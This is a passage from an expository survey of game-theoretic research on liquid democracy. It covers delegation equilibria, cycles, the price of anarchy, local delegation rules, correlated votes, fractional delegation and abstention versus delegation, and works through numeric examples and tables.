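Some groups have no pure equilibrium in this model. Brill and colleagues give an example with four voters, here called Wim, Xenia, Yara and Zoe.

| Voter | Position | Probability of voting | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wim | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Xenia | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Yara | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Zoe | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Xenia and Zoe accept nobody else, so they name no proxy. Wim accepts everyone, and Yara accepts Wim and Xenia. Suppose Yara names Wim. If he named her too, he would gain nothing when she didn't vote, because her delegation would lead back to him, so he does best by naming Zoe (0.520 against 0.508 for naming Yara). Yara's vote may now end up with Zoe, whom she does not accept, so she switches to Xenia. Wim then switches to Yara (0.531 against 0.520 for naming Zoe), because Xenia may now vote when Yara does not. Yara's vote can then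 no longer reach Zoe through Wim, and Wim votes far more often than Xenia, so Yara returns to him and the sequence starts again.

An equilibrium always exists if everyone's probability of voting is 0 or 1, or if there are only two voters. One also exists for three voters if acceptance is mutual, meaning that whenever one voter accepts another, the other accepts her. With four voters, mutual acceptance doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, even if everyone has the same tolerance. Brill and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists if all voters accept only people to their left, or if all accept only people to their right. The same is true if the rules forbid chains of more than two people, which would stop Wim from passing Yara's vote to Zoe.

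Such failures seem to be rare. Brill and colleagues generated 20,000 groups of up to 100 voters, gave everyone in a group the same tolerance, and let them revise their choices in turn. Every group reached an equilibrium. Like the voters who took turns in Bloembergen and colleagues' study, these voters could see where a delegation would lead. They also knew how often everyone along the delegation chain would vote, which real users could only estimate from past participation.

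### Why cycles form in equilibrium

Brill and colleagues prove that if acceptance is mutual and nobody's probability of voting is exactly 0 or 1, then in any equilibrium, every connected group of two or more voters contains exactly one cycle.

Suppose such a group had no cycle. Its delegations would then end with someone, Nora, who has named nobody, and at least one person, Omar, would have named her. Omar would do this only if he accepted Nora, so she accepts him too. If Nora named Omar in return, her payoff would stay the same whenever she voted or neither of them did. But if only Omar voted, she would have a ballot she was happy with instead of none. She therefore gains by naming him, so the original delegations were not an equilibrium.

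A connected group of voters can have at most one cycle. If a group of *k* voters has a cycle, each voter has named exactly one proxy, so there are *k* links. Connecting *k* voters takes *k* − 1 links, and the one remaining link can create only one cycle.

Both assumptions are necessary. Nora would gain nothing by naming Omar if he never voted or if she always did. If she did not accept him, she would rather lose her vote than delegate to him. In simulations without mutual acceptance, almost all connected groups still had a cycle. The average cycle had about four members when there were 20 voters and about six when there were 200. The distance between the two members furthest apart averaged 0.09 with 20 voters and 0.02 with 200.

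A loop that helps the person who closes it can harm others. In another example, three voters with a tolerance of 0.4 are at 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88 on a line. The middle voter votes 90 per cent of the time and the outer two 10 per cent. Their total payoff is highest when both outer voters name the middle one as their delegate and the middle voter names nobody. But the middle voter gains 0.0002 by naming the voter on the left. This loses 0.0032 for the voter on the right, whose ballot may now go to the voter on the left.

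### How well the voters do

Brill and colleagues compared the sum of payoffs in equilibrium with an upper bound. The bound adds up the payoff each voter would get from her ideal arrangement, in which her vote passes through everyone she accepts, starting with the nearest. Voters' ideal arrangements usually conflict, so a group can rarely reach the bound. In groups of five to eight voters, where they could find the true optimum, the bound was about 3 per cent above that optimum.

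| Number of voters | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs in equilibrium, share of the bound | 97.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Payoffs without delegation, share of the bound | 53.6% | 49.6% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| Votes cast in equilibrium | 95% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Votes cast after cutting each cycle at one point | 86% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Votes cast without delegation | 50% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

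The results without delegation are close to 50 per cent because Brill and colleagues drew each voter's probability of voting at random between 0 and 1, so many voters had someone nearby who voted often. A platform where almost everybody is usually absent might do much worse, and the guarantee for such cases is weak. Each voter can secure τᵢ times her probability of voting by naming nobody, and no arrangement gives her more than τᵢ. If everyone votes at least 20 per cent of the time, the best possible total is therefore at most five times the total in the worst equilibrium. If the probabilities can be arbitrarily small, this ratio has no limit.

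### If turning up is a choice

In the default delegation model, voters choose who should stand in for them, but not whether to vote. Their probabilities of voting are given, so the model does not include the cost of an informed vote, and it also leaves out a proxy's accuracy. Brill and colleagues leave voting costs and voluntary participation to future work.

If participation were a choice, voters could again lose their votes. Suppose Hana and Ivo name each other as standing proxies and then decide separately whether to read the lease and vote. The payoffs are the same as in their original game, with "stay away" in place of "delegate", so in the mixed equilibrium they again lose both votes one time in nine.

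Suppose that three trustees with the same accuracy and effort form a loop. A trustee who stays away is represented if either of the others votes, so the three face the volunteer's dilemma. When all three randomise in the same way, they lose their votes 19 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in the game where delegating replaced voting. The loop preserves more votes when at least one of them votes, but this makes each trustee more willing to stay away. Their expected payoff is 0.7 in both games, which is what each could get by voting.

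## How good the equilibria are

A delegation profile can be good for the voters and still produce bad decisions, so its quality depends on what we measure. Average accuracy is the mean of the voters' inherited accuracies. Total payoff is the sum of the voters' payoffs. Majority accuracy is the probability that the weighted majority picks the correct option, which is meaningful only if the same option is correct for everyone.

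For *n* voters, total payoff equals *n* times average accuracy, minus the total effort of everyone who votes directly. Bloembergen and colleagues judge equilibria mainly by average accuracy.

### A hundred voters and one poor judge

Bloembergen and colleagues give an example where the equilibrium is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Suppose 100 voters have the same type. Voter 1 has an accuracy of 0.52, votes without effort and cannot delegate to anyone. The other 99 are experts with an accuracy of 1 and an effort of 0.49, and they can delegate to anybody. An expert gets 0.51 by voting and 0.52 by delegating to voter 1. So no expert votes in equilibrium, and voter 1 casts all 100 votes.

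| | Average accuracy | Total payoff | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows voter 1 (equilibrium) | 0.52 | 52.00 | 0.52 |
| Everyone votes | 0.9952 | 51.01 | 1 |
| One expert votes for all the experts | 0.9952 | 99.03 | 1 |

If one expert voted and the others followed her, she would lose 0.01 and the other 98 would gain 0.48 each, or 47.04 in total. Her payoff doesn't include their gains, so she doesn't vote. The charity trustees could hope to settle on their better equilibrium by talking, but here every equilibrium has the same result.

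If everyone voted directly, average accuracy would nearly double, but total payoff would fall slightly, because 99 people would do work that one could do for all of them. Total payoff seems the right measure if the decision affects only the voters. If it also affects other people, accuracy matters more, since they gain nothing from the time the experts save.

### What voters are sure to get

In every equilibrium of the delegation game, including the one in this example, no voter is worse off than if everyone had voted directly. A voter can get *q* − *e* by voting directly, whatever the others do, so she gets at least that much in equilibrium. The total payoff is therefore also at least as high as when everyone votes. This guarantee does not hold when voters choose all at once and misjudge one another, as the simulated voters who ended up in cycles did.

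The same reasoning bounds the loss of accuracy. A delegator inherits an accuracy of at least *q* − *e*, so delegating lowers her accuracy by no more than the effort she saves. In the example, the effort the experts save, averaged over the whole group, is 0.4851, and average accuracy falls by 0.4752. If effort averaged 0.025, as in the simulations, average accuracy in any equilibrium would be at most 0.025 below that of universal direct voting.

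### The price of anarchy and the gain

The price of anarchy is the highest average accuracy of any delegation profile, divided by the average accuracy in the worst pure equilibrium. In the example it is 0.9952 / 0.52, or about 1.91. It is always at least 1, because the equilibrium is itself a possible profile, and at most 2, because every voter's accuracy is at least 0.5 in equilibrium and can never exceed 1.

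The gain is the average accuracy in the worst equilibrium minus the average accuracy when everyone votes directly. Both averages lie between 0.5 and 1, so the gain lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example it is −0.4752. The gain can also be large and positive. Suppose one voter has an accuracy of 1, 99 others have an accuracy of 0.51 and can delegate only to her, and voting takes no effort. Average accuracy is 0.5149 if everyone votes directly and 1 in equilibrium, so the gain is 0.4851.

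The worst possible price of anarchy and gain can both occur with just two voters. Suppose the voters have the same type, perfect accuracy and an effort of 0.5, and they delegate to each other. Each gets 0.5 from this cycle and would also get 0.5 by voting, so neither has a reason to switch. If both voted, average accuracy would rise from 0.5 to 1, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the gain is −0.5. If voting took slightly less effort, either voter would do better by voting, and the cycle would not be an equilibrium.

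Such extreme values require people who would almost as soon toss a coin as study the issue. When effort is lower, equilibria are better. Suppose that everyone has the same type and can delegate to anyone, and that the most accurate voter has accuracy *Q* and effort *e*. In equilibrium, the sole voter's accuracy is at least *Q* − *e*, so the price of anarchy is at most

Q / (Q − e)

For Hana, the most accurate of the three trustees, *Q* is 0.90 and *e* is 0.15, so the limit is 1.2. The actual ratio is 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, because in the worse equilibrium Ivo votes on behalf of all three. With the same *Q* and *e* = 0.02, the limit would be about 1.02.

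### Better ballots and worse majorities

In the housing cooperative, delegating to a slightly better judge could make the group's decision worse. The same can happen in an equilibrium with the highest possible average accuracy. Suppose that five voters have the same type, voting takes no effort and anyone can delegate to anyone. One voter has an accuracy of 0.8 and the others 0.7. In equilibrium, all four delegate to the best voter, and average accuracy rises from 0.72 to 0.80. But the majority is now right only when she is, which is 80 per cent of the time. If all five voted directly, it would be right 86.3 per cent of the time.

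| Number who delegate to the best voter | Average accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 86.3% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 84.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 80.0% |

Once two people have delegated, the best voter holds three of the five votes and the remaining ballots cannot change the result. The loss of accuracy is greater in larger groups. With 100 voters with accuracy 0.7 instead of four, the group would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time if everyone voted directly, but still only 80 per cent of the time in the equilibrium.

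The spread of possible results explains the difference. With five separate ballots, the expected number of correct votes is 3.6, with a standard deviation of 1. If everyone follows the best voter, the expected number rises to 4, but the standard deviation rises to 2 because either all five votes are correct or none are. The average is further above the majority threshold of 2.5 votes, but results below the threshold are more likely.

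This comparison assumes that people who have to vote also study the issue. If Downs is right, many would not. If the other four tossed coins instead, the majority of five separate ballots would be right only 61 per cent of the time, and following the best voter would be clearly better. Delegation is therefore most likely to make the majority less accurate in groups where people would have studied the issue anyway.

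### Rules that voters follow

Several researchers assume that voters follow a fixed rule, such as delegating to a random acquaintance who is better informed, and compare the majority's accuracy with that under direct voting. They do not ask whether following the rule is rational for each voter. In these models one option is correct for everyone, voting takes no effort, and a voter's accuracy may be below one half.

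The best-known result is negative. In their model, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, let voters delegate only to acquaintances whose accuracy is higher than their own by at least a fixed margin. A voter "approves" such acquaintances. A rule is local if each voter's decision depends only on whom she knows and which of them she approves. Kahng and colleagues ask two things of a rule:

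- *Positive gain.* For every large enough number of voters, there is some network where the rule beats direct voting by at least a fixed amount.
- *Do no harm.* As the number of voters grows, the most that the rule can lose to direct voting in any network shrinks to zero.

A sensible delegation rule can make the group less accurate. Suppose one voter has an accuracy of 4/5, and the others have an accuracy of 2/3 and know only her. If they all delegate to her, the group is right 80 per cent of the time. If everyone votes directly, the group's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as it grows, so the loss from delegating approaches 20 percentage points.

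A more cautious rule might avoid this failure, for instance by having voters keep their votes when they approve only one person. But Kahng and colleagues prove that no local rule can meet both requirements. Their proof has three steps:

1. To beat direct voting anywhere, a rule must sometimes make people delegate. So for some numbers *k* and *m*, a voter who knows *m* people and approves *k* of them delegates with a positive probability.
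2. Build a large network in which many voters are in exactly this position and approve the same *k* experts. Add a large group of isolated voters whose accuracy is just high enough for direct voting to be right almost always.
3. Under the rule, a predictable share of the votes goes to the experts. The remaining correct votes almost certainly fall short of a majority, so the group decides wrongly if all *k* experts make a mistake.

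If each expert has accuracy *c*, the probability that all *k* of them are wrong is (1 − *c*)^*k*. This probability does not shrink as the electorate grows, because the rule determines *k*. The problem is that no voter can see how many others rely on the same experts. The result also holds if voters can tell which of their acquaintances is the most accurate, because the experts in the proof are all equally accurate.

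In the proof, voters can delegate only to better judges, so the result does not depend on anyone choosing badly. But the proof concerns the worst possible network, which may be unlike any real one. Kahng and colleagues leave to future work the question of how local rules perform in a typical network.

They also describe a central procedure, GreedyCap, that does meet both requirements. It finds the person whom the most voters approve, gives that person some of their votes up to a limit, removes everyone involved and repeats. The guarantee requires all accuracies to stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. It also requires the limit to keep rising with the number of voters *n*, but more slowly than the square root of the natural logarithm of *n*, which is only 3.7 for a million voters.

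Without the condition on accuracies, delegating even one vote can make the group less likely to be right. Suppose that *k* voters are always right, *k* − 1 are always wrong, and two more have accuracies of 1/3 and 2/3. The group is right if at least one of those two is right, which happens with probability 7/9. If the worse of the two delegates to the better, the probability falls to 2/3, however large *k* is.

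### When a less accurate delegate is better

Relying on the same person can make a good majority worse, but it can also help a group that would usually choose wrongly. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, describe an electorate where slightly fewer than half of the voters are always wrong. The others each have an accuracy of 0.99 and all know one person with an accuracy of, say, 0.98. If they vote directly, the correct option wins only if all of them choose it, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters. If they all delegate to the less accurate person, the group is right 98 per cent of the time.

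The other example has five voters, with accuracies of 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Voter 4 can delegate to voter 2 or voter 3, and voter 5 can delegate to voter 3.

| Delegations | Average accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 79.5% |
| 4 to 2 | 0.64 | 67.5% |
| 4 to 3 | 0.68 | 77.5% |
| 5 to 3 | 0.70 | 79.0% |
| 4 and 5 to 3 | 0.72 | 70.0% |
| 4 to 2, and 5 to 3 | 0.68 | 85.0% |

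In the best arrangement, voter 4 accepts an accuracy of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Voters 2 and 3 then hold two votes each, and voter 1 is always right, so the majority is right whenever voter 2 or voter 3 is. In the delegation game without effort, voters 4 and 5 both delegate to voter 3 in equilibrium. This gives the highest average accuracy in the table but the second-lowest majority accuracy.

Voters acting separately are unlikely to find the best delegations, and even a coordinator who knew the whole network and everyone's accuracy would struggle. Caragiannis and Micha prove that finding delegations whose majority accuracy is within 1/16 of the best possible is NP-hard, so there is again no known fast method. In the networks they use for the proof, one voter is always right and everyone else has an accuracy of 0.5. The best outcome is for two of the others to hold equal numbers of votes, so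 that the voter who is always right breaks the tie when they disagree. The group is then right 75 per cent of the time. Any other division of the votes gives at most 68.75 per cent, and finding an equal division is as hard as solving a logic problem known to be hard.

Caragiannis and Micha also compare local rules with two simple alternatives: nobody delegates, or everyone who knows a certain person delegates to her. If the required margin in accuracy is small, then for every local rule there is an electorate where it does almost 50 percentage points worse than the better alternative. The proof uses voters who have already made up their minds and whom the potential delegators do not know. Depending on how those voters are split, the delegators may need to vote together or separately for the correct option to win, and a local rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

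These examples rely on large blocs of voters who are certain to be right or wrong, or on a specially built network. They show that delegating to better judges does not always help, but they do not show how often it hurts.

### When the votes stay spread out

Results are better if enough people keep voting. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) drops the network, so that anyone may delegate to anyone, and draws voters' accuracies at random. It shows that delegation does no harm in large groups if two conditions almost always hold. The largest share of votes held by one person must shrink toward zero as the group grows, and delegation must raise average accuracy by at least a fixed amount.

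The proof again depends on the spread of results. If nobody holds more than *C* of the *n* votes, the standard deviation of the number of correct votes is at most √(*nC*)/2. For 10,000 voters and a largest weight of 100, that limit is 500 votes, or 5 per cent of the total. As the group grows, the spread becomes small compared with the improvement in average accuracy. So either average accuracy was clearly below one half before anyone delegated, and direct voting would almost certainly have failed anyway, or it is clearly above one half afterwards, and delegation almost certainly succeeds.

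Halpern and colleagues prove that three kinds of behaviour satisfy these conditions for any continuous distribution of accuracies:

- *Upward delegation.* Each voter delegates with the same probability, below 1, to a random person who is more accurate.
- *Confidence-based delegation.* Less accurate voters are more likely to delegate, but they choose their proxy completely at random.
- *General continuous delegation.* Each voter delegates with the same probability, below 1, and is more likely to choose an accurate proxy than an inaccurate one.

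Choosing a proxy at random can help when less accurate voters delegate more often. Suppose that half of the voters have an accuracy of 0.7 and delegate 20 per cent of the time, while the other half have an accuracy of 0.5 and delegate 60 per cent of the time. Two thirds of those who vote directly are then from the more accurate half. The average accuracy of all direct voters is 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the whole group, so a vote delegated to one of them at random has a better than average chance of being correct.

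These guarantees apply to very large groups, and a real group may not be large enough. For upward delegation with 10,000 voters, the formula of Halpern and colleagues implies that the most accurate voter holds about 113 votes on average if people delegate half of the time. If they delegate 90 per cent of the time, she holds about 4,100 votes, or 41 per cent of the total. Even with a million voters, she would hold about 26 per cent at that rate.

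In the delegation game, when voters of the same type can all delegate to one another, a single voter ends up casting all their votes, however large the group is. The good results of Halpern and colleagues therefore depend on people who keep voting directly even though they could easily find a better judge. Halpern and colleagues suggest that some people may be reluctant to delegate, which seems plausible, but the game's payoffs give them no reason to be.

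### The shape of the network

The structure of a network can also keep votes from concentrating on a few people. In *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) use the model of Kahng and colleagues to look for networks in which simple local rules are safe. Under one of their rules, a voter delegates to a random acquaintance she approves, but only if she approves enough of them. When everyone knows everyone, the most accurate people approve too few others to delegate, so the votes are spread among them. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this rule does no harm in large groups where everyone knows everyone, or where everyone knows the same number of randomly chosen people.

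They also prove that delegation helps in every such large group, provided that enough people delegate and average accuracy is just below one half. Kahng and colleagues had required only that delegation help in at least one network. Average accuracy must be just below one half because delegation can make a big difference only when direct voting would narrowly fail.

Two further results cover networks in which nobody has too many acquaintances, and networks in which everybody has a fair number. Both require accuracies to stay away from 0 and 1, and in the second, people delegate only if they approve at least two thirds of their acquaintances. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude from these results that delegation works best when people do not differ too much in how many others they know. The star-shaped network, where everyone knows the same expert and nobody else, is the opposite extreme.

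The limit on acquaintances is very strict. If each proxy must be at least 0.1 more accurate than the voter who delegates to them, a chain can have no more than ten steps, but the number of votes that reach one person can still multiply at every step. To guarantee that this does no harm, the most acquaintances any voter has must be below the twentieth root of the number of voters, which is about 2 for a million voters. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so delegation may also be safe in networks that break it. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest checking whether real social networks meet their conditions.

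Delegation is also fairly harmless when it is rare. If 10,000 people vote directly, each with an accuracy of 0.7, the number of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 46, so moving a dozen votes will seldom change the result. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the harm disappears as the group grows if the number of delegators increases more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, again provided that accuracies stay away from 0 and 1.

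### Delegates who make the same mistakes

Spreading votes over many delegates works only if the delegates are not all wrong at the same time. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people delegate first and then a public report appears, which may help some voters and mislead others.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 voters ignore such reports and have an accuracy of 0.6. The other 100 rely on the report, and each is always right if it is sound and right 40 per cent of the time if it is misleading. If both kinds of report are equally likely, the 100 have an average accuracy of 0.7, so the 900 have a reason to delegate to them. If they do, and each of the 100 receives nine votes, the group is right only about half of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong when the report is misleading. If everyone votes directly, the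 900 provide a correct majority almost every time, whichever report appears.

Nobody in this example holds more than 1 per cent of the votes, so limiting each person's weight would not have helped. Gilbert and colleagues prove that delegating by average accuracy can do harm in this way, and that delegating to people with lower average accuracy is sometimes better. If all the voters relied on the report except a few with a steady accuracy of 0.6, the group would do better to follow those few.

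One solution from Gilbert and colleagues is for voters to delegate only to people who are more accurate than they are, whatever the report turns out to be. Under certain conditions, the guarantees for ordinary accuracies still hold, but few people may qualify as delegates. Voters must also know how others would react to a report that has not yet arrived. Gilbert and colleagues assume that voters get this information from an outside source, such as a reputation system, and leave how to obtain it reliably to future work.

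### Giving away part of a vote

If a voter can delegate part of her vote and keep the rest, she can use a more accurate voter's knowledge as well as her own. Suppose one voter has an accuracy of 0.9, four others have 0.7, and all five make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes directly | 89.0% |
| All four delegate to the best voter | 90.0% |
| One of the four delegates to the best voter | 91.0% |
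| Each of the four gives 30% of her vote to the best voter | 91.7% |

In the last arrangement, the best voter holds 2.2 votes and the others hold 0.7 each, so she wins unless all four others oppose her. This is the best possible way to combine five such judgements, and whole votes cannot reproduce it. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021) proves in general that split delegations can always achieve the highest possible majority accuracy, while undivided ones sometimes cannot.

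But voters who want only their own ballots to be accurate would not choose this arrangement. A voter's average accuracy is 0.76 if she delegates 30 per cent of her vote and 0.90 if she delegates all of it. In equilibrium, all four would delegate everything to the best voter, and the group would be right 90 per cent of the time. Splitting therefore raises the price of anarchy for majority accuracy slightly, from 1.011 to 1.019, because it improves the best possible result but doesn't change the equilibrium.

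The loss is bigger in large groups. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* finds that, as the number of voters grows, this price of anarchy approaches 1 divided by the accuracy of the best voter, with or without splitting. If her accuracy is 0.8, the limit is 1.25, because the group would almost always be right under the best arrangement, while in the worst equilibrium she alone decides.

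## When voters care who wins

In the delegation game, a voter is satisfied when the ballot cast for her is right, even if it is on the losing side. Suppose instead that she cares about the result. She gets 1 if the group chooses the correct option and 0 if it doesn't, minus the cost of any effort she makes. For now, the same option is correct for everyone. Effort is worth less to her than in the delegation game, because her ballot seldom decides the result. But she also has a new reason to vote, because a separate judgement can make the majority more accurate even if it is no better than those the group already has.

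### Pivotal votes

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the result. In a committee of five, suppose that four members are each independently right with probability 0.7. They split evenly with probability 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.265, and the fifth member's vote matters only when they do. If she studies the issue and raises her accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7, she adds 0.2 × 0.265 = 0.053 to the chance of a correct result. In the delegation game, the same improvement would be worth 0.2 to her. With 100 other voters instead of four, an even split happens about once in 77,000 decisions, and her effort raises the chance of a correct result by less than three in a million.

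The value of studying also depends on how many others study. Suppose all five members start with an accuracy of 0.5 and can raise it to 0.7.

| Others who study | What one more member adds by studying | Group accuracy if she does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 | 0.575 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.837 |

If studying costs 0.06, four members study in equilibrium and the fifth relies on them. Her studying would be worth 0.053 to each of the five, or 0.265 in total, but she alone would bear the cost. If studying costs 0.08, nobody studies, and the committee does no better than a coin toss.

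Economists studied this kind of free riding before they turned to liquid democracy. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, studied how a committee's size and voting rule affect its members' willingness to gather information. Martinelli (2006), in *Would rational voters acquire costly information?*, found that the amount of information each voter gathers approaches zero as the electorate grows. But the majority can still almost always be right if the first bit of information takes almost no effort to get. For example, if 10,001 voters are each right 51 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

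Delegation changes the incentive to study because it makes some votes more likely to be pivotal. Suppose studying costs 0.08 and four members of the committee delegate to the fifth. She now decides alone, so studying is worth the full 0.2 to her and raises the committee's chance of being right from 50 to 70 per cent. Her payoff after subtracting the cost is 0.62, compared with 0.50 if nobody studied. If studying costs only 0.05, however, all five would study without delegation, and the committee would be right 84 per cent of the time. Leaving the decision to one member is still an equilibrium in that case, but a worse one.

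The same concern arises in investment funds. Fund managers traditionally cast their investors' votes, but some now let investors choose between delegating to the fund and voting themselves. In *Voting Choice*, Malenko and Malenko (2025) find that this choice generally benefits investors who have different information, but that it may reduce the manager's effort to collect information. If investors want different things, they may keep too many votes because they put their own preferences ahead of better information.

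### An expert and two people who could become experts

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with costly information. An expert, here called Petra, has an accuracy of 0.7 and always votes. Amir and Bea each have an accuracy of 0.6 and can raise it to 0.7 at a cost of *c*. The table shows Amir's payoff.

| Amir | Bea studies and votes | Bea votes without studying | Bea delegates to Petra |
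|---|---|---|---|
| studies and votes | 0.784 − c | 0.742 − c | 0.700 − c |
| votes without studying | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.700 |
| delegates to Petra | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

If Bea studies, Amir gains 0.784 − 0.742 = 0.042 by studying too. Both therefore study and vote in equilibrium if *c* is at most 0.042, and the group is right with probability 0.784.

It is also an equilibrium for both to delegate, whatever the cost of studying. Petra then holds all three votes, and if Amir took his back, she would still outvote him two to one. Since he cannot change the result alone, he gains nothing by studying, and neither does Bea. They can get stuck with an accuracy of 0.7 even when studying costs almost nothing and both would be better off if both studied.

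If *c* is above 0.042, Petra decides alone in every pure equilibrium. Mooers and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that Amir and Bea would both vote without studying in this case. If they did, the group would be right with probability 0.696, and either of them could raise this to 0.700 by delegating. The paper's later comparison of the voting systems has the correct result.

In the delegation game, Amir and Bea would not study at any positive cost *c*, because each would get 0.7 − *c* by studying and voting but 0.7 by delegating to Petra. If they care about the result, they may study, because three separate judgements with an accuracy of 0.7 are better than one. Similarly, the five voters in the earlier example, one with an accuracy of 0.8 and four with 0.7, could all keep voting in equilibrium if they cared about the result, because majority accuracy would fall if any of the others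 delegated to the best voter.

Now suppose that Amir and Bea can abstain but cannot delegate. If Bea votes without studying, Amir gets only 0.650 by abstaining, because her vote and Petra's would often cancel out and leave the decision to a coin toss. Voting gives him 0.696 if he doesn't study and 0.742 if he does, so he gains 0.046 by studying. When *c* is between 0.042 and 0.046, there is therefore an equilibrium in which both vote and one of them studies. The group is then right with probability 0.742, compared with 0.700 when delegation is possible, because delegation gives a badly informed voter an easy alternative to studying.

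That harm occurs only in a narrow range of costs, and free riding is a bigger problem under both systems. For any *c* below 0.126, the three members' combined payoff would be higher if both studied than if Petra decided alone. The example also fixes Petra's accuracy, so it leaves out the main benefit of delegation in the committee of five, where holding other people's votes gave one member a reason to study.

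### Delegating or abstaining

Even when voting is free, a poorly informed voter may help the group by abstaining. If Petra and Amir are the only voters and a coin toss breaks ties, the group is right 65 per cent of the time when both vote and 70 per cent of the time when Amir abstains. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) called this problem the "swing voter's curse". An uninformed voter whose vote decides the result may well be overruling somebody who knows more.

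Abstention gives more influence to everyone who still votes, while delegation gives it to a particular person. To compare the two, Mooers and colleagues study groups with at least one expert and at least two other members, who all want the same result and can vote for free. Everyone knows who the experts are and how accurate they are. The other members' accuracies vary continuously between 0.5 and the experts' accuracy, and each member knows only her own. A delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert. In the equilibria they consider, members of the same kind follow the same strategy. All experts vote, and the others vote only if their accuracy is above some cutoff.

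Their theorem has two parts:

- *Compared with voting by all.* In any such group, some equilibrium with delegation makes a correct decision strictly more likely than if everyone votes. The same is not true of abstention. In some groups, voting by all is better than every equilibrium in which people may abstain with positive probability.
- *Compared with each other.* In some groups, the best equilibrium with delegation beats every equilibrium with abstention, and in other groups the reverse is true.

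The proof uses McLennan's 1998 result that when everyone has the same payoff, the best combination of strategies is an equilibrium, because anyone who gained by changing her strategy would make everyone better off. Mooers and colleagues therefore only need to show that everyone voting is not an equilibrium when people can delegate. The best combination must then include some delegation and do better than everyone voting.

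The argument is simplest for an odd number of voters and one expert. A voter whose accuracy is barely above 0.5 can change the outcome only if the others are evenly split. The expert's side of that split is more likely to be right, because she is more accurate than the average voter on the other side. The voter should therefore delegate to her instead of casting an almost random ballot.

If the same voter abstained, a coin toss would break the resulting tie. That is no better than voting with an accuracy of 0.5, so everyone voting remains an equilibrium when abstention is the only alternative. If the number of voters is even, everyone voting is not an equilibrium, and abstention can also always improve on it.

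The improvement the theorem guarantees may be tiny. Suppose one expert has an accuracy of 0.7, and the two other members' accuracies are mostly close to hers and average 0.65. (Their density is proportional to the square of the distance from 0.5.) The group is right 74.1 per cent of the time if everyone votes and 70 per cent of the time in the only equilibrium with abstention. In the best equilibrium with delegation, a member delegates about one time in fifty, and the group does better than if everyone votes by less than 0.03 of a percentage point. In the numerical examples of Mooers and colleagues, the best equilibria with delegation or abstention are typically 1 to 3 per cent better than having everyone vote.

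The guarantee also requires that some voters might know almost nothing. With an odd number of voters and one expert with an accuracy of 0.7, the guarantee fails if everyone else is known to have an accuracy above about 0.604.

Abstention does better in another of their examples, which has one expert with an accuracy of 0.7 and eight others whose accuracies are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Voting system | Who does not vote in the best equilibrium | Group is right |
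|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | nobody | 75.7% |
| Delegation allowed | members with an accuracy below 0.524 | 76.8% |
| Abstention allowed | members with an accuracy below 0.574 | 77.0% |

Of the eight, on average about one delegates in the second system and about three abstain in the third. Delegation has to be rarer because all the delegated votes go to one person. The second system also has an equilibrium in which all eight delegate and the group is right only 70 per cent of the time. When Mooers and colleagues tested the theory in experiments, people delegated much more than the best equilibrium requires.

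When interests differ, a voter can delegate to someone who wants what she wants, but this doesn't always give delegation an advantage over abstention. Mooers and colleagues show this in another example with three voters. The expert has an accuracy of 0.8 and the other two have 0.6, and each of these two shares the expert's interests with probability one half. In the best equilibrium, they vote if their interests differ from the expert's and otherwise delegate, or abstain if they can't delegate. Their expected payoff is 0.564 under both systems. When only one of the two agrees with the expert, delegation helps that voter by giving the expert control, but it lowers the other voter's expected payoff by the same amount.

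Casting only part of a vote can work better than delegating. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* describes three voters who want the same result. Two have an ordinary accuracy. The third either has the same accuracy or is always right, and only she knows which, so the other two cannot tell whether to delegate to her. But if each voter casts a full vote when she is certain and 0.4 of a vote otherwise, a third voter who is always right outweighs the other two, whose votes total 0.8.

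### Partisans and bad equilibria

*Information aggregation with delegation of votes* adds partisans, who want one option to win whether or not it is correct. Voting is free, everyone chooses at the same time, and people may vote, abstain or delegate to anyone. For voters who want the correct option to win, the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one under direct or representative democracy. This is true whether voters know one another's accuracies and loyalties or only their own.

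The reason is again McLennan's result. Partisans always vote for their side, so the truth-seekers can treat those votes as given and look for their best joint response. Delegation only adds to the strategies they can use.

In the simplest case, there are no partisans and only one expert, and the paper shows how many people should delegate. If the expert's accuracy is *r* and everyone else's is *q*, her judgement is worth as much as *w* of theirs, where

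w = log(r / (1 − r)) / log(q / (1 − q))

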